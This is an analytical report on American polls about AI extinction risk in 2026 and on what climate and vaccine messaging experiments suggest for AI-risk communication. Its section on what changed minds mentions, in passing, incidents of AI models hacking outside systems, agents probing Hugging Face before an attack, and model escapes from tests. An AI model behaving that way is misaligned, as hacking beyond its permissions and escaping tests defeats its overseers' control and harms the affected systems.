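The surveys asked different questions, so the last column shouldn't be read as showing a surge. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and also tell Jain that extinction is unlikely. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". Together, the five surveys suggest that most Americans now accept that the risk exists, while perhaps a quarter think extinction will probably happen.

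Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI. This may partly explain why weapons of mass destruction placed above extinction in the Seismic ranking.

What people seem to want done depends on the options they are given. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI down without stopping it. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if they could. The October poll in which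 64% called AI development "too fast", reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), also doesn't distinguish support for a pause from support for a slowdown.

### What changed people's minds in 2026?

At least three things could have raised fear of catastrophe in 2026: warnings from the people who run AI companies, the incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems, and people's own experience of AI at work and at home.

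The timing of the September polls makes the warnings look important. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Public First began its survey for Politico within days. About half of its respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in those leaders, because people may distrust an executive's judgement and still believe that the executive is afraid.

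But the incidents were in the news at the same time as the warnings. The Express Tribune's report on the Politico poll linked to a story about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face before the main attack. Recent escapes of models from tests make an essay calling for a slowdown more convincing, and the escapes get more coverage when a chief executive is calling for a slowdown. A poll taken during this period measures their combined effect, plus whatever people already believed. It can't separate them, because there is no group of Americans who heard about the escapes but not the warnings.

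Americans grew more uneasy about AI in daily life between 2025 and 2026. By March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025, and that this share rose 13 points among people under 30. Using AI doesn't seem to explain much of this unease. In August 2026, half of Americans and 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

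People's view of AI in their own lives barely changed after the incidents and the warnings. Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life in September and got 53%, practically the same as in March. Hoes and Gilardi similarly found, on a smaller scale, that people's ratings of existential and immediate risks behave like two separate attitudes, and that a message about one has little effect on the other. The poll is also weak evidence against the distraction argument, since pessimism about everyday harms didn't fall noticeably while executives were talking about extinction.

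In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% of liberals in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. In an Engagious focus group, CEOs' warnings convinced liberals but not conservatives, while the Hugging Face incident convinced both. If the same is true of the wider public, a rise confined to liberals looks more like an effect of warnings than of incidents. But the difference could equally be due to President Trump's dismissal of warnings about existential risk, since conservatives who would otherwise have become more worried may have followed him. The two polls were also three years apart, so they can't show when liberals changed their minds.

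An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show one group an executive's warning, another an account of the Hugging Face incident, a third both and a fourth neither, then question everyone again a month later in a survey that seemed unrelated. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two. That is a large survey, but smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's three combined. However, most participants will already have heard about the warnings or the incidents, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder.

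### Can extinction engage the public after all?

In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that messages centred on existential risk had not led to sustained public action. They suggested psychological reasons for this, including that people push away thoughts of death and find exponential change hard to imagine. Survey data seemed to be consistent with this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings became more common.

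The 2026 polls are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view, that people can't take extinction seriously. Most Americans now tell pollsters the risk is at least moderate, including 60% of Trump voters. The fall to 36% may partly reflect differences between surveys, since it would be meaningful only if both surveys had used the same question in the same countries. Even if the fall was real, it doesn't describe American opinion in the autumn of 2026.

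The claim about mobilisation has held up better. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest ever, held in London in February 2026. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison favours the petition, but 300 is a small turnout for a cause that most people say worries them.

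The mobilisation evidence, the British trial and the Seismic ranking all predate the summer's incidents, so participants had to imagine a machine that its makers couldn't control. The same messages may anger people more easily now that they can remember a real example. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and the share of Americans who told Rutgers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Their anger may be more about jobs or electricity bills than extinction, in which case a campaign about extinction would gain little from it.

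## What happens when climate experts' framings reach the public?

Climate researchers have tested warnings about a global danger on far more people than AI researchers have. In their largest experiment, a gloomy message made people more willing to spread information about climate change but less willing to do tedious work to help. In other experiments, telling people how many scientists agree had much more effect on their beliefs about what scientists think than on their support for policies. Some of these findings probably apply to AI, but the one about scientific agreement is hard to transfer.

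### Lost in translation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses terms that many people misunderstand. In *Climate change challenge*, Ignon describes a 2021 study in which Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 20 Americans about eight of these terms. Participants found "mitigation" the hardest to understand. Climate scientists use it for actions that slow climate change, but more than half of participants connected it with law or insurance, and some confused it with mediation. "Sustainable development" seemed easier, but 65% of participants thought that "development" meant housing and infrastructure.

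Even the easiest term, "abrupt change", misled people, who were surprised to learn that such change can take centuries. An advocate who only asked whether people understood the term would have missed this. Twenty interviews can reveal common misreadings but are too few to measure how common they are; the 65% figure, for example, has a margin of error of about 21 points.

Plainer wording helps people understand, but it may not make them more likely to act. *How the phrasing of climate change terminology impacts people's understanding* (Reinsberg, Wallot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 285 people, mostly in Germany, were randomly assigned to read either sentences from IPCC reports or simpler versions. For example, "mitigation policies" became "policies that reduce emissions to stop climate change from getting worse". People who read the simpler versions understood the terms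 better overall, though not every term. They were no more likely to say they would take public transport or use less disposable tableware, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a small increase. It also did not cover political action.

Simplifying a term can also change the claim. The simpler sentence about tipping points described them as points "where it is too late to stop climate change". The IPCC uses the term to mean an irreversible change in the climate system, such as the loss of an ice sheet, and people could still limit further warming after that. The new wording is easier to understand, but it is less accurate and makes the situation sound more hopeless.

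### Do apocalyptic warnings backfire?

Climate advocates have long worried that frightening people makes them stop listening. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer argue that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect that belief by doubting that the climate is changing. They found that people with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical after dire messages without solutions, but less sceptical when the messages included solutions.

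The evidence for this was thin. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes one of the two experiments, which had 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences about injustice. Scepticism was 29% higher in the first group. With about 22 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.84 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a very large effect for a word puzzle, so the 29% is probably too high.

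In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg and Willer called their original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Small studies have also misled advocates in favor of threatening messages. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening climate message made young adults see more risk and want to become activists. When Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated it with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, neither effect appeared.

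A much larger experiment suggests that whether a gloomy message works depends on what the advocate wants people to do. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 climate messages and exercises or to a control group, which read a literary passage. The gloomy message told readers they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" (quoted in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism*, 2024).

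| Outcome | Best result from any of the 11 | Effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | +2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer | No clear effect |
| Support for climate policy (0–100) | +2.6 points, from writing a letter to a future generation | No clear effect overall, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
| Willingness to share climate information | +12.1%, from the gloomy message | +12.1% |
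| Pages of a tree-planting task (0–8) | No increase | A decrease |

To plant trees, participants had to search through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, the researchers paid for a real tree. The task therefore tests commitment better than a question about intentions does, although it is an unusual kind of climate action.

The gloomy message could have both effects because sharing takes one click, and a frightened person has an obvious reason to alert others. Planting takes time and concentration, and that effort may seem pointless if the problem is enormous and one more tree will hardly matter. But despair can't fully explain the results, because the information participants could share was a practical tip, that eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions from food. Someone who thought nothing could help would have little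 reason to pass it on.

The time required may also explain why some messages and exercises reduced tree planting. Those that did took the longest to complete, and people who had already spent several minutes on one may have wanted to finish the survey. Vlasceanu and colleagues still found some reductions after adjusting for time, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. They found less support for the idea that people planted less because sharing made them feel they had done their part. People willing to share planted more trees in every group, although this may only show that committed people do more of everything.

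Resilience goes too far in concluding that critics are right to worry that gloom can "demoralize the public into inaction". Giving up on a number puzzle at the end of a survey is very different from giving up on climate politics. The task was also poorly suited to detecting increases in effort, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages and could not have done more.

The fall in policy support among doubters is more worrying for advocates, because doubters are the people a campaign most needs to persuade. The gloomy message lowered their support for climate policy while making many of them more willing to share, so an advocate who looked only at shares would have counted it as a success.

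In a related study, academics predicted the effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting. British parliamentary staff were also wrong about whether politicians would sign a statement about extinction. Advocates should therefore probably be wary of anyone's intuition, including their own, about which message will make people act.

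### What does scientific agreement change?

Between 97% and 99.9% of peer-reviewed climate research supports the conclusion that humans are changing the climate. Many people think scientists are more divided, so campaigners tell them how widely scientists agree.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the best international test. It randomly assigned 10,527 people to read that 97% of climate scientists agree, the same statement plus a second one that 88% agree climate change is a crisis, or a control message. The table gives the effects of the first message in standard deviations and shows how the average reader would compare with the control group.

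| Outcome | Effect | Share of the control group the average reader would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

In the last column, 50% would mean the message had no effect. People clearly learned what scientists think, which is unsurprising because they had just read it. Their own beliefs changed much less, and their support for public action hardly changed.

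According to the gateway belief model, the theory behind these messages, learning about the consensus changes people's own beliefs and worries, which then change the policies they support. If each step passed on a fifth of the change, an effect of 0.47 on perceived agreement would become 0.09 on belief and 0.02 on policy support, which is close to what Većkalov and colleagues measured. They did not test this chain, so the calculation only shows that the tiny effect on policy is compatible with the theory. It also shows why a campaign could teach millions of people about a consensus without winning many supporters for a law.

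The participants may have had less to learn than most people. They were recruited through social media, 68% had a degree, and on average they already thought that 85% of scientists agreed. Participants who started with lower estimates changed them more, which is also why the message corrected the views of right-leaning people and those who distrust climate scientists somewhat more than those of others.

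Adding that 88% of scientists consider climate change a crisis did not make people more worried or more supportive of action than the 97% figure alone. One reason may be that participants already guessed 84% on average. Another may be that the 88% figure implies noticeable dissent, and earlier research suggests that even a little visible disagreement among scientists weakens this kind of message.

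American evidence is slightly more encouraging. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six significantly changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. According to the Stanford Woods Institute, messages about scientific consensus did the most to convince people that temperatures had risen. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Voelkel compared short messages to a session of physical therapy, which can point the way to lasting improvement but won't provide it alone.

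### Who is speaking?

People may respond to who is talking about climate change as well as to what they say. That could help explain why Republicans and Democrats ended up so far apart, even if climate messages usually have small effects in the intended direction.

Hart and Nisbet (2012), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, showed 240 American adults news stories about how climate change could harm people's health, and varied who the victims were. The stories widened the gap between Republicans and Democrats on climate policy, and some Republicans became less supportive than Republicans who read no such story. This happened without a politician telling them which side to take. By then many people already associated the issue with Democrats, and Republicans probably found it easier to dismiss harm to people they did not identify with.

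To explain that association, Merkley and Stecula (2021) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that news coverage regularly gave Republicans cues from Democratic politicians, and that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction. On this account, organised denial by conservatives is only part of the explanation. Democrats who warned about climate change may have helped turn Republicans against the science, even when their warnings were accurate.

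To separate the effect of a message from the effect of its messenger, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant. Suppose that 40% of Republicans support a climate law when they read nothing, 44% when they read a warning from a scientist, and 37% when they read the same warning from a Democratic senator. The scientist's version raises support by 4 points and the senator's lowers it by 3, so changing the speaker changes support by 7 points. A researcher who tested only the senator's version might wrongly conclude that the warning itself had backfired.

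The larger experiments suggest that climate information alone rarely polarizes the parties. Voelkel and colleagues found their messages worked about equally well across party lines, and Većkalov and colleagues found no backfire on the right. Both results fit Coppock's argument that people on opposing sides respond similarly to the same information. Hart and Nisbet's result could be an exception for a particular kind of story, but their experiment was small. Advocates should probably worry less about conservatives rejecting evidence than about one party becoming the only one that talks about it.

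### A dead dog and a climate law

Many people who worry about climate change do nothing political because they don't expect it to make a difference. In *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), only 18% of the Americans surveyed agreed that the government responds when groups of citizens push for policies on issues like climate change. The researchers tested whether news of a success could change this. In August 2022 the United States had passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in its history, but many people who cared about the climate had not noticed.

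The researchers recruited about 6,000 people who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that the government had made substantial progress that year. A third watched a control video about emissions targets, and another third watched a video about the new law and how far it would cut emissions. The rest watched the video about the law, then a five-minute cartoon about Annie, whose dog dies in a heatwave. Annie is furious and hopeless until she meets a man organising a march. Thousands join, the march makes the national news, and the government eventually passes a climate bill.

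The facts about the law made people slightly more confident that citizens can influence the government, by 0.07 standard deviations, but did not make them take more action. Adding the cartoon raised that confidence by a further 0.5 standard deviations. Viewers gave 19% more to groups that lobby for climate policy, out of a prize that one participant would win. They were also 54% more likely to look for information about climate marches, but not detectably more likely to try to email Congress.

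These effects are unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researcher. One to four days later, most participants took another survey under a different researcher's name. None of them said they had noticed that the surveys were connected, and the cartoon's effects were still strong.

It is harder to say which part of the cartoon mattered. Everyone who watched it had first learned about the law, so Page and colleagues can't show whether a true success was necessary or whether an inspiring story would have been enough. The cartoon made people more hopeful and motivated, but also sadder and angrier. It was fiction, and it credited a march with a law whose real history was more complicated. Advocates who borrowed the technique would have to decide how much credit they could honestly give protesters.

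The sample also limits the result. Of the participants, 59% were Democrats and only 9% were Republicans, and most were already very worried. The cartoon got concerned people to do more, but persuading people who aren't concerned is a different task.

A larger experiment supports the idea that people act when they think action works. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one combined descriptions of successful campaigns, including one that had helped advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act, with a promise that taking part would make people happier and a request to write about their own experiences. It increased climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, far more than short messages usually change attitudes.

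Vlasceanu, who worked on this experiment and the 63-country one, says in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) that scaring people does not work for collective action. That is too simple, because another of the best approaches in the experiment, which also worked on Republicans, warned that pollution was "tainting our lands before it is too late", and Annie's story begins with a death. Alarm may well be useful if people can also see something to do about it, and hopelessness seems a more likely problem than fear.

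### Which lessons apply to AI?

All of these climate experiments tested members of the public, so they can't show whether officials would respond differently to the same message. A message could still influence politicians who never saw it if it got many people to write to their representatives. Goldwert and colleagues cite research showing that policymakers underestimate how much their constituents support clean energy, and Page and colleagues cite experiments in which contact from citizens changed legislators' votes. However, the cartoon did not increase emails to Congress.

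The lesson about vocabulary is the easiest to apply to AI risk. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, but many people may think of car wheels or political alliances. Twenty interviews would be a cheap way to find out how people understand the word. Advocates should then ask AI researchers to check any simpler wording, in case it makes the risk sound more certain than it is.

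The difference between sharing a post and doing something harder probably applies to AI warnings too, because nothing about it seems specific to the climate. This matters to anyone who judges AI videos by their views. A title with "murder" in it helped one video reach 10 million people, but the climate results give little reason to assume the viewers did anything difficult afterward. To find out, researchers could show people an AI warning, offer them both a post to share and a harder task such as phoning a representative, and compare the results with a control group.

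Consensus messages suit AI risk much less well. Climate campaigners can truthfully say that nearly all scientists agree, whereas AI experts disagree about catastrophe. A list of famous signatories shows that some experts are worried, but not what share. Advocates could look for a narrower claim that nearly all researchers accept, perhaps that developers can't yet reliably predict how their most advanced models will behave. Even then, if the climate results are a guide, people would learn what researchers think but mostly keep their own views on policy.

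A story like Annie's needs a victory to describe. Climate campaigners could cite a law worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but people campaigning against AI catastrophe have much less to cite. A smaller success might be enough, such as a state safety law or a company that changed its plans after public pressure, but nobody knows how large a success must be to convince people that their own effort matters.

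AI advocates may still have time to avoid the climate movement's partisan split. Majorities of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives are not party politicians. But since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. If Merkley and Stecula are right about the climate split, advocates should want Republican politicians to warn about AI as often as Democrats do, and should start recruiting them before voters associate the issue with one party.

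## What happens when medical experts' framings of vaccines reach the public?

Telling Czechs how many doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines led more of them to get vaccinated. Similar messages about how many climate scientists agree barely changed people's support for public action. But in an American trial, vaccine information from the national public health agency made the most hesitant parents less willing to vaccinate, even though it corrected a false belief about vaccines.

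### Fewer false beliefs, less vaccination

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on 1,759 American parents in the summer of 2011. Most of the material came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One group read a correction explaining that evidence does not support a link between the vaccine and autism. Another read about the symptoms and dangers of the three diseases, a third read a mother's story about her baby son's hospital stay with measles, and a fourth saw pictures of sick children. The control group read about feeding birds.

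The table gives odds ratios, which compare each group's answers with the control group's. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group's odds of giving a higher answer were half the control group's. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Message | Belief that some vaccines cause autism | Expectation of serious side effects | Intent to vaccinate a future child |
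|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.55* | 0.81 | 0.52* |
| Disease risks | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mother's story | 1.35 | 1.92* | 1.09 |
| Pictures | 1.47* | 1.18 | 1.29 |

None of the messages increased parents' intent to vaccinate. The correction reduced belief in the false claim it addressed, but it also reduced intent, mostly among the third of parents who had been least favourable to vaccines in a survey about 12 days earlier. Among them, about 70% of the control group said they were very likely to give a future child the vaccine, compared with 45% of those who read the correction.

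A parent can give up one objection to a vaccine without changing their mind about it. For example, a parent might worry about autism, fevers and drug companies' profits. The correction deals with autism, but reading about vaccine safety may remind the parent of the other two worries just before they are asked whether they would vaccinate. Nyhan and colleagues suggest something similar, that parents recalled other concerns to defend their existing attitudes. The trial offers little direct support for this explanation, because parents who read the correction were no more worried about side effects than the control group.

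The fall from 70% to 45% is also less dramatic than it sounds. The least favourable parents were close to neutral on average (3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5), and a parent who moved from "very likely" to the next answer down would count towards the fall, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of them would refuse the vaccine. With only about 130 of these parents in each group, the 25-point fall has a margin of error of about 11 points. It is still unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the pictures affected belief in a link with autism is much weaker.

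### Did the reversal happen again?

Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern in a survey experiment on the flu vaccine. Among people who were very concerned about side effects, reading a correction reduced the share who believed that the vaccine could give them flu from 70% to 51%, according to GBH (2014), a public broadcaster in Boston. But the correction also reduced the share of worried people who intended to get the vaccine from 46% to 28%, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. The experiment had 822 participants in three groups, and only some of them were worried about side effects.

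Other researchers have struggled to reproduce such reversals. Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated the flu correction as part of a larger experiment and found no backfire. Pluviano and colleagues reported in 2017 that attempts to promote vaccines strengthened misconceptions, but Ecker and colleagues found no such effect in 2023, either immediately or later, according to FORRT's replication database entry *Misinformation lingers in memory*. The Communication Initiative's *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* says the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample.

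*A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017) used a design close to the original MMR trial, with 585 parents and a control text about feeding birds. The correction made parents less likely to expect serious side effects but no less likely to believe that the vaccine causes autism. Nyhan and colleagues had found the opposite on both questions. Since similar corrections changed different beliefs in different samples, it seems unwise to base a communication strategy on any one result.

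These replications don't all test the same claim. Ecker and colleagues tested whether corrections strengthened misconceptions, whereas the reversals in the MMR and flu trials were in people's intentions to vaccinate. Debate about backfire often conflates the two. The evidence supports a more modest warning that correcting a false belief doesn't reliably make people act differently.

### Should experts admit the drawbacks?

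Health officials also have to decide how much to say about a vaccine's real risks. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, compared open and vague messages in experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Open messages about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

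When the facts about a vaccine were neutral or positive, openness increased support for it, as Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* explains. Officials therefore face a dilemma only if there is bad news to disclose. In that case, they have to compare a loss now with a possible gain later:

net gain from openness = (gain in each later campaign × number of later campaigns) − loss now

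If openness lowered acceptance by 3 percentage points in the current campaign, and the extra trust raised it by 1 point in each later one, the total gain would equal the loss after three later campaigns and exceed it after a fourth. If the extra trust added 3 points each time, one later campaign would offset the loss. But during a deadly pandemic, 3 points of acceptance could save more lives than several points in a later campaign against a milder disease.

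Petersen and colleagues measured the loss in acceptance and the gain in trust, but not whether people with more trust accepted the next vaccine, so the long-term benefit is plausible but not demonstrated. Petersen argues that people put off by honest information have specific reasons for hesitating, which officials can still discuss with them. *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) describes a study of 1.1 million people that is consistent with this view. It found that most hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines reflected concrete concerns that faded over time. But the study followed people as evidence about the vaccines accumulated, so it can't show that openness changed their minds.

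Openness may also earn more trust from sceptics. In a British trial from April 2021, described by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people with neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines found a balanced message slightly more trustworthy than a persuasive one. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a trial, since people often don't know what changed their minds and may prefer to blame someone else.

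Experts' authority also depends on the institution that speaks for them. The MMR correction came from the website of the CDC, which now disputes it. Since November 2025, Nautilus reports, the agency has stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. Any campaign that relies on a single official body runs the risk that the body will change its position.

### What Czech doctors really thought

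*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that an expert message can change behaviour. In February 2021, Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which all doctors have to join. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, but about 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, so the survey was probably accurate.

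In a sample of 2,101 adults, about nine in ten underestimated the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines. The average guess was 61%, and the most common was 50%. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists contributed to this misperception by giving sceptical doctors as much space as the majority.

In March 2021, Bartoš and colleagues showed a random half of the sample three charts of how many doctors trusted the vaccines, wanted one themselves and would recommend one to patients. The other half saw nothing about the survey of doctors. The researchers then asked everyone about their vaccinations in 11 more surveys, which ran until late November.

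| Outcome | Effect of seeing the charts |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of doctors who trust the vaccines, after two weeks | +5 points |
| Intention to get vaccinated, after two weeks | About +3 points |
| Vaccinated, July to November | +3.5 to +4.4 points |

The effect on vaccination appeared gradually as more people became eligible, and then lasted. By summer, 70% to 75% of the control group had received at least one dose, so raising that share by 4 percentage points reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about a seventh. For comparison, *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* cites a Swedish trial in which paying people about $24 raised vaccination by 4.2 points.

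Participants reported their own vaccinations, but few seem to have lied. A second survey company asked the same people, and only two of those who had reported a vaccination contradicted themselves, one from each group. The size of the effect is less certain. People who saw the charts happened to start out slightly less likely to be vaccinated, and the higher estimate adjusts for this. Either estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true effect could be below 1 point or above 7.

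A 5-point change in what people thought about doctors was followed by a 4-point change in vaccination, which is surprising after the climate results. One likely reason is that the doctors' answers bore directly on the decision each person faced. Knowing that nine in ten doctors want a vaccine for themselves helps someone judge whether it is safe, but someone who learns that climate scientists agree about the cause of warming still has to decide whether a carbon tax is a good idea.

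The Czech message also corrected a larger mistake than the climate message did. It worked mainly on people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines and people who had not planned to get vaccinated, although Bartoš and colleagues call these subgroup results tentative.

The source of the message may also have mattered. Nyhan and colleagues didn't tell parents that the texts came from the CDC or any other source, although parents rate their child's doctor as the most trusted source on vaccine safety. The Czech charts showed only what doctors thought. Readers could also accept them without giving up a belief about the vaccine itself, so sceptics may have had less to argue against.

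### Texts that remind

Many people who are willing to get vaccinated never get round to it, and a reminder may be all they need. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to get one of 22 text-message reminders about flu vaccination or no message. The reminders raised vaccination by 2.0 percentage points on average, from a base of 29.4%. The messages included a joke about the flu and a request to text back a promise, according to the Communication Initiative's summary of the trial. The most effective message, which said a flu shot was "waiting for you", raised vaccination by 2.9 points. The best result among 22 messages is usually partly due to luck, and after adjusting for this the researchers estimated the effect at 2.7 points.

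In a larger, later trial in November 2022, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, sent reminders about COVID-19 boosters to patients of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. The trial covered 3.66 million people who had already had their first course of vaccine. Within 30 days, 5.09% of the control group got a booster at CVS. The eight reminders raised this by an average of 1.05 percentage points, or about a fifth.

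Sending any reminder mattered much more than choosing the best one. The best message added 1.18 percentage points and the worst 0.96, after a similar adjustment for luck. If CVS texted a million patients, the worst message would lead to about 9,600 extra boosters, and switching to the best would add 2,200 more. Mentioning that the CDC recommended boosters added 0.07 points to the plain reminder, which could easily be chance. Expert authority may do little for people who have already accepted the vaccine. Offering a free return trip to the pharmacy also added nothing.

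Milkman, Ellis and colleagues showed the messages to 199 members of the public and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs, and told them roughly how many people in the control group had got a booster. Both groups wrongly expected the offer of a free ride to work best.

| | Forecast for the free ride | Correlation between forecasts and results |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25.4% vaccinated | −0.01 |
| Behavioural scientists | 11.9% vaccinated | 0.24 |
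| Actual result | 6.1% vaccinated | |

The scientists' forecasts were closer to the real figures, but they still overestimated the effect of every message by a factor of two to seven. Their higher correlation is weak evidence that they were better at predicting which messages would work best, because a correlation based on eight messages is very imprecise. The messages also differed so little that they were bound to be hard to rank. In the Walmart trial, neither experts nor laypeople predicted the most effective message. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title by reanalysing that trial and others. In one of them, the scientists' forecasts were compared with a rule that no message would have any effect.

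### Seventy-five emails to legislators

Few vaccine trials include policymakers, but Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested whether scientific information changed how American state legislators talked about the pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, they randomly assigned three-quarters of about 4,000 legislators on health committees, along with their staff, to receive up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021. The rest received none. In each email, a named researcher linked to a short fact sheet on a current concern, such as masks or drug overdoses, and offered to answer questions.

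Legislators in the email group published 24% more social media posts that combined COVID-19 with research language, but the numbers were small. They averaged 1.59 such posts in 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group, and about 70% of all the legislators published none. The email group used more statistical terms and more concepts such as "risk factors", but published 69% fewer posts about creating or sharing new research. The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 31%, apparently a misreading of the rate ratio of 0.31.

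Scott and colleagues counted phrases and did not check whether the posts were accurate. A legislator could have copied a phrase from a fact sheet without understanding it, or used a statistic to defend a position they already held. The trial didn't measure votes. It also can't separate the effect of the fact sheets from that of contact with researchers, because each mailing led to about two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify.

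The results can't show which audience is easier to persuade, because the public and the legislators were treated so differently. A Czech participant saw three charts once, while a legislator could get an email every week for a year and ask its author questions. Such contact suits an audience of a few thousand but would be too expensive for a whole country. Scott and colleagues also cite evidence that lawmakers trust research from universities more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks, so people who brief officials about AI may do better if an academic sends the email.

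### No appointment to book

The CVS vaccine texts named one action, included a link to book it and promised protection to the person who took it. Messages about AI catastrophe can't offer people a comparable way to protect themselves. A person can phone their representative, but the call makes little difference unless many others phone too, and they may never learn whether it helped. Reminders could still be useful for people who already support AI regulation but haven't contacted anyone about it.

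AI advocates also lack a messenger like the family doctor, whom people trust with their child's health. Most people have never met an AI researcher. No organization can contact every AI researcher the way the Czech Medical Chamber can contact Czech doctors. Advocates could still survey researchers and the public on the same narrow claim before building a campaign around it. The Czech approach needs experts who agree and a public that thinks they don't, because otherwise there is little misperception to correct.

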